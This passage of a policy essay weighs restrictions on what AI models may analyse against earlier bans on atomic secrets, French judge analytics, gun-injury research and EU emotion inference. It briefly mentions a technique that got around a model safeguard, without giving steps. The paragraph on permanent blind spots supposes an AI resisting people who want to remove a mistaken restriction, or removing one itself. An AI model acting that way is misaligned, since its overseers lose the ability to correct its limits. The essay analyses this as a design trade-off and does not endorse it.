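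The order was meant to keep a risky capability from foreigners, but it also cut off American hospitals, programmers and software defenders from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. A rule agreed in advance would have let the company prepare. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate the severity of ways around a safeguard. The criteria are how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first criterion.

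Such a scale would help people agree on the facts, but not on how much risk to accept in exchange for new medicines. A developer has no special claim to decide that for everyone. Elected governments have a better claim, though a government may also want to restrict a subject because it is embarrassing, as the Chinese examples show. Publishing the list of restricted subjects, with the reasons, would make such restrictions easier to spot.

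### An adviser with a permanent blind spot

Present restrictions are mild in one respect, because people can still consult a weaker model, a textbook or a human expert. The situation would be different if a society relied on an adviser far more capable than any person, and that adviser could never analyse a particular subject.

Suppose a city asks such an adviser to choose a lining for its water pipes, but the adviser is not allowed to analyse toxicology. It compares 100 materials by cost and durability, and ten of them are toxic. If toxicity is unrelated to price, the cheapest material has a 10% chance of being toxic, whoever chooses it. But if the toxic materials are also the ten cheapest, an engineer who compares three materials at random and takes the cheapest picks a toxic one about 27% of the time, while the adviser, which compares all 100, picks a toxic one every time.

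A more capable adviser can do more harm through its blind spot, because it searches harder for whatever looks best by the measures it has. This happens when the hidden drawback tends to accompany a visible advantage, which is common because people often make things cheaper by cutting corners that the buyer can't see.

A shared adviser also makes mistakes harder to discover. If 100 cities each choose their own lining, some will choose badly, and doctors can compare them with the others. But if they all follow the same advice, they may all be poisoned at once, leaving no healthy city for comparison.

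The obvious remedy is for the adviser to say that it hasn't considered toxicity and that somebody else should, like Fable's visible fallback. This would work well for pipes. In a less obvious case, the adviser would need to understand some toxicology to recognise that it was relevant. The city would also need toxicologists. After decades of relying on an excellent adviser for everything else, fewer people may study the one field in which it can't help them, especially if they must work without the tools that every other science uses.

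A lawyer doesn't diagnose illnesses, and this harms nobody as long as there are doctors. A society could similarly use several AI systems, each barred from different topics, and let them check one another's work. This would protect it from errors but weaken the restrictions, because an AI that may not study toxicology could learn a great deal about it when one that may rejects its proposals, just as the laboratory's AI learns about Ana from the plans she rejects.

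The adviser's ignorance would be most serious if the forbidden subject were people. It could plan an evacuation that moves a million residents in six hours if everyone leaves when told to, but it would not foresee that parents would first drive to their children's schools. The restriction would keep the adviser from manipulating people, but also from noticing when someone else did. The adviser also could not warn its users that a small group had gained control over it, because it would have no model of the group or its aims.

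How permanent the blind spot is depends on whether the builders make the restriction one of the AI's own goals. If they do, it would survive self-modification better, but by the same reasoning the AI would resist people who wanted to remove it, even if they had discovered that it was a mistake. Anthropic revised Fable's restrictions several times in five months as it learned which ones were too broad. Builders who want to be able to make such revisions would have to leave the restriction outside the AI's goals, where the AI would have more reason to remove it.

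## What earlier bans on analysing a subject did

Governments have sometimes banned people from analysing a subject, as well as from publishing about it. The restrictions on public AI models are only months old, but some of these older bans have lasted for decades, long enough to show what happened to the knowledge and to the people who wanted it.

Defenders of such bans usually take their vocabulary from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues exceptions to the common presumption that knowledge is good. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Its categories include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genome of a deadly pathogen; idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details; and attention hazards, which come from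 pointing people towards something already known.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do. An "unveiling" hazard, for example, threatens arrangements that work only while everyone is equally ignorant. If people knew who would fall ill, the healthy would stop buying health insurance and the sick could not afford it.

By this definition, the danger comes from information spreading, so a ban on analysis goes further than necessary. The argument for such a ban is that information can't leak if nobody has worked it out.

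### Atomic secrets

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material is what lawyers call "born secret": it is secret from the moment someone conceives it, as EBSCO explains. A physicist who thought of a new weapon principle on her own would have created a government secret, even if no official had heard of it. The rule works like a permitted list, because everything in the field stays secret until officials release it.

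In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not need to prove that anyone had leaked the information or that officials had ever classified it. It had to show only that the information met the Act's definition of restricted data and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires.

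Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote the article, describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland, 2005). He had worked out the principle from interviews, visits to weapons factories and published material. The government offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, but the magazine refused. On 9 March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

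According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the block lasted six months and nineteen days. During that time the government created an attention hazard, because the lawsuit itself revealed information. Experts had to explain in writing why the article was dangerous, and one affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* confirmed that certain lines described, in general terms, the idea behind the first successful American hydrogen bombs. Until then, a reader could have taken Morland's account for an amateur's guess. Four physicists who later wrote *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book on the case, complained to a senator at the time that the government's own filings had confirmed the design.

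Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then set out his own version in a letter, which a Wisconsin newspaper printed in September. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. So no higher court ruled on whether the government may treat a private person's ideas as born secret, and the rule is still law.

Secrecy did not stop the idea behind the hydrogen bomb from spreading. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs before Morland started his research. Secrecy has protected technical data much better, since the exact dimensions, materials and test results that a builder would need are still not public. It may not be the only reason so few countries have such weapons, because the nuclear material is also very hard to make.

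The law covers thoughts, but officials could not detect Morland's. They acted when a draft of the article reached them. In practice, the ban worked like an output filter and did not restrict the analysis itself.

### French judges

In March 2019 France passed a law making court rulings free to everyone in electronic form. Article 33 of the same law bans reusing judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, according to Artificial Lawyer's *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* (2019), which forecast the most harm to companies selling predictions about lawsuits. The ban covers any reuse with this "purpose or result", as translated in ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*, so a scholar who never meant to profile a judge could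 still break the law.

One trigger for the French ban was a machine-learning project that compared judges in asylum cases and found large differences between them. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) called the ban disproportionate because it also covers ordinary legal scholarship about a named judge.

The reasons for France's ban on profiling judges are better than this criticism suggests. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* gives the aim as limiting forum shopping, in which litigants look for the court most likely to favour them. France's Constitutional Council accepted in 2019 that profiling could also expose judges to pressure. The ban also reflects a French view, discussed in Shefet's *Profiling of judges* (2020), that the judge is an institution and a ruling belongs to the court, not to the person who wrote it.

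This is close to Bostrom's unveiling hazard. As an invented example, suppose one judge grants 20% of claims, another grants 60%, and each hears half the cases. A claimant who doesn't know this has a 40% chance of winning. If the richer half of the claimants buy a prediction tool and arrange to appear before the lenient judge, their chance rises to 60% and everyone else's falls to 20%.

But the ban leaves the differences between judges in place and makes it a crime to measure them. In the United States, where scholars may study individual judges, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in 2007 that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. A government that wants fairer courts needs such figures, and a claimant who has lost could reasonably want them too.

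There seem to be no reported prosecutions under Article 33 and no measurements of its effect on research or forum shopping. The ban may have deterred people without any trials, which would leave little evidence to count.

The French law forbids people to connect facts that remain public. The rulings are published and most still name the judges, so anyone with a spreadsheet could rebuild the forbidden statistics for one court in an afternoon. The law therefore works like the penalty on the laboratory's AI for analysing Ana, and it deters only people who are likely to be caught. A company that sells judge profiles has to advertise them, which makes it easier to catch than a large law firm that keeps a private table. Researchers may also still compare courts, and if a small court has only one judge for asylum cases, the court's figure for those cases serves as a proxy for the judge's.

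### Gun injuries

By the early 1990s, public health researchers in the United States had found that a gun in the home raises the risk of homicide. WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding* reports that the National Rifle Association, the country's main gun lobby, accused the researchers of bias and pressed Congress to cut funding for such work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. In 1996 Jay Dickey, a congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to a spending bill that barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

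The sentence does not mention research, but Congress also earmarked $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had been spending on firearm injury research, according to Giffords' *Here are the gun violence research projects the CDC is funding*. Giffords campaigns for gun control, but others give much the same account. In PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*, Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre at the time, describes the amendment as a compromise that saved the rest of the centre's work, and also as a warning: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." The CDC kept funding some studies for a short while, but after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999, the money for gun research fell steeply.

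| Period | Federal money for research on gun injuries |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.6 million at the CDC |
| 1997–2019 | Almost nothing at the CDC; other agencies still funded some work |
| 2020 | $25 million, half to the CDC and half to the National Institutes of Health |
| 2026 (committee proposals) | House of Representatives: nothing; Senate: no change |

The 2020 figure comes from Good Morning America's *Congress approves unprecedented $25 million gun violence research*. After inflation, it was about six times what the CDC had spent in 1996. The 2026 proposals appear in two 2025 statements from the campaign group Giffords, *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research* and *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs*.

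This is the only one of the four bans whose effects researchers have measured in any detail. Congressional Digest cites a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which found that research publications on gun violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012. The number of researchers in the field also fell. KFF Health News' *Congress to fund gun violence research for the first time since 1990s* cites a 2017 analysis which found that guns killed about as many people as sepsis but received less than 1% as much research funding. For deaths of children and teenagers, Popular Science's *Congress is putting money toward gun violence research* puts annual research funding at about $12 million for guns, $88 million for car crashes and $355 million for cancer, which killed fewer of them than guns did.

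The gun industry disputes that there was a ban. A trade body quoted in TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* points out that the CDC went on studying guns and suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges, and violence in the city of Wilmington. The industry is right about the rule's wording, and the $12 million shows that federal funding never stopped completely. Other causes may also have contributed to the fall in publications. But a fall of almost two-thirds is hard to explain by a rule against advocacy alone, unless officials applied it far more broadly.

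CDC officials had good reason to avoid funding gun studies. Suppose an official values a gun study at 1 and the centre's other work, which Congress could abolish, at 100. The study is then worth funding only if the chance that it provokes Congress into abolishing that work is below 1%. Nobody can be that sure how politicians will read a paper on guns in the home, so a careful official funds something else. The wide margin on Fable 5's filter reflects similar caution, but Anthropic chose the size of that margin and could measure it, whereas nobody at the CDC ever wrote down how wide theirs was.

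### Emotions at work

The European Union's AI Act is the closest of the four to a restriction on an AI, because it bans certain inferences by machines. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law anywhere to set such prohibitions. Among other things, an AI may not infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not sort people by race or political opinion using their faces or other bodily features, or predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

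The stated reason for the emotion ban falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only harm from true information. According to Danish guidance, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, AI cannot reliably infer emotions, and attempts to do so at work can lead to surveillance and unequal treatment. The worry is partly that the answers are false and that employers will act on them anyway. In Security.NL's *AP*, the chairman of the Dutch data protection authority similarly explains that a fast heartbeat doesn't always mean fear and a loud voice doesn't always mean anger.

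Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a system may detect that somebody is smiling but may not conclude that the person is happy. It may also detect tiredness, which counts as a physical state. A call centre could perhaps record how often each employee smiles and leave the manager to conclude who is happy, though the manager's guess would be no more reliable than the machine's.

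Enforcement has been light so far. The head of Spain's AI regulator told El País in February that his agency had monitored thousands of systems and was sure that no prohibited AI was operating on the Spanish market (*Alberto Gago, director de la Aesia*, 2026). The agency had 35 employees and relied on complaints, press reports, questions to suppliers and an automatic scan. These methods might all miss a system that one company uses quietly on its own staff. Denmark's regulator announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

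In the clearest case, Italy's data protection authority in May 2026 warned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan whose software read employees' messages on Slack and Microsoft Teams to estimate their stress (PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026)). Employees chose whether to use it, and their employer could request a report on the whole group. According to Mondaq's *Analysis Of Work-related Stress Using AI*, the authority's position was that employers may not have information about their workers' emotional well-being for any purpose, including prevention. The authority found no actual violation and imposed no fine, but told the company to prevent even indirect disclosure to employers. The decision rests mainly on Italian privacy law, though it also cites the AI Act. The legal basis matters because the Danish guidance applies the Act's emotion ban only to inferences from biometric data, such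 as voices and faces, and Myndoor analysed text.

The Commission's AI Office gained its own enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Its first formal requests for information, later that month, concerned the safety of general-purpose models and the copyright status of their training data, not banned inferences (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but as of early December 2026 there seem to be no reports of a fine for a banned inference. No one seems to have measured whether employers infer emotions less than before the ban.

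The newest additions to Article 5, in force since 2 December, restrict systems from generating sexual images made without consent and images of child abuse, but do not restrict what systems infer. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ability to produce such images does not by itself make a system unlawful, but a system that could foreseeably produce them is unlawful if it lacks adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters. European law therefore treats the methods developers use to restrict a model as possible evidence of compliance.

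### Who kept the knowledge

None of the four bans removed the knowledge from everyone. American weapons laboratories and several foreign governments kept the bomb designs. In France, a lawyer who has appeared before a judge thirty times still knows a good deal about that judge's habits, and clients who can afford such a lawyer benefit. Privately funded researchers and universities went on studying gun injuries.

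The EU's ban has the most deliberate exception, which is for the police. The European Parliament wanted an unconditional ban on emotion inference by the police, but the final Act only classifies such systems as high-risk, according to a summary of Bouchagiar, in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems in law enforcement until 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For now, an employer may not infer that a worker is anxious, but the police may infer that a suspect is, subject mainly to data protection law. If the technology is too unreliable for judging employees, it is hard to see why it is reliable enough for interrogating suspects.

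In each case, the people and organisations that work in public lost the most, because they are the easiest to stop. They included a magazine, companies with websites, scholars who sign their papers and a federal agency whose budget Congress can read. The vetting programmes for restricted AI models are better designed in this respect, since a scientist can at least apply for access.

### What fell into neglect

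Bans can also hinder work on related subjects. Laser fusion, a possible source of energy, shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb, and the United States kept part of its laser fusion research secret until the 1990s, although scientists in Germany and Japan were publishing similar work. The Italian decision may make it harder for a company to notice when a department is close to exhaustion, which was the start-up's aim.

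A field does not recover as soon as a ban on studying it ends. Congress declared in 2018 that the CDC was free to study gun violence, but it provided no money until the budget for 2020. Even then, Good Morning America's *Decades-long gap in gun violence research funding* reported that the interruption was still limiting knowledge of the subject. Researchers who might have spent their careers on it had chosen other subjects, and they had trained no students in it. Losing specialists is worse than losing a set of results, because a field also needs specialists to judge which questions are worth asking. An AI might catch up much faster once a restriction was lifted, since O'Brien and colleagues needed only hours of training to teach their models some of the missing biology.

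### The case for such bans

Measurements of these bans favour the critics, largely regardless of merit, because the harms that a successful ban prevents never happen and so can't be measured. A researcher can count the papers that nobody wrote about guns, but not the judges whom litigants would have put under pressure or the workers who would have lost their jobs because a camera misread their faces.

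Bostrom's categories also help to identify where bans work best. Secrecy about weapons has protected data for decades because the data are detailed, expensive to reproduce and held by few people, but it could not protect an idea that clever people kept having independently. The emotion ban instead protects people in an unequal relationship, since a worker can't easily refuse an employer, so it would still be justified if machines learned to read emotions perfectly. A similar argument can be made for the French ban, because prediction tools would mostly help litigants who can pay for them.

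Supporters of Dickey's amendment could fairly argue that taxpayers who own guns should not have to pay for a campaign against guns. Rosenberg had said publicly in 1994 that he wanted to change how Americans saw guns, as health campaigns had done with cigarettes. A rule against campaigning by federal researchers is reasonable, but Congress enforced it by threatening the whole centre's budget, so officials avoided the subject instead of studying it more neutrally.

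Dickey came to regret the result. In 2012 he and Rosenberg, by then friends, wrote a newspaper article calling for research into preventing gun injuries. The amendment lasts only a year at a time because it is part of an annual spending bill, but Congress has put it into every such bill since 1997. The expiry date made little difference because renewing the rule was the easy choice. Dickey could change his mind because other people had kept studying the subject and could tell him what was missing. An AI under the same restriction could not discover those gaps for itself.
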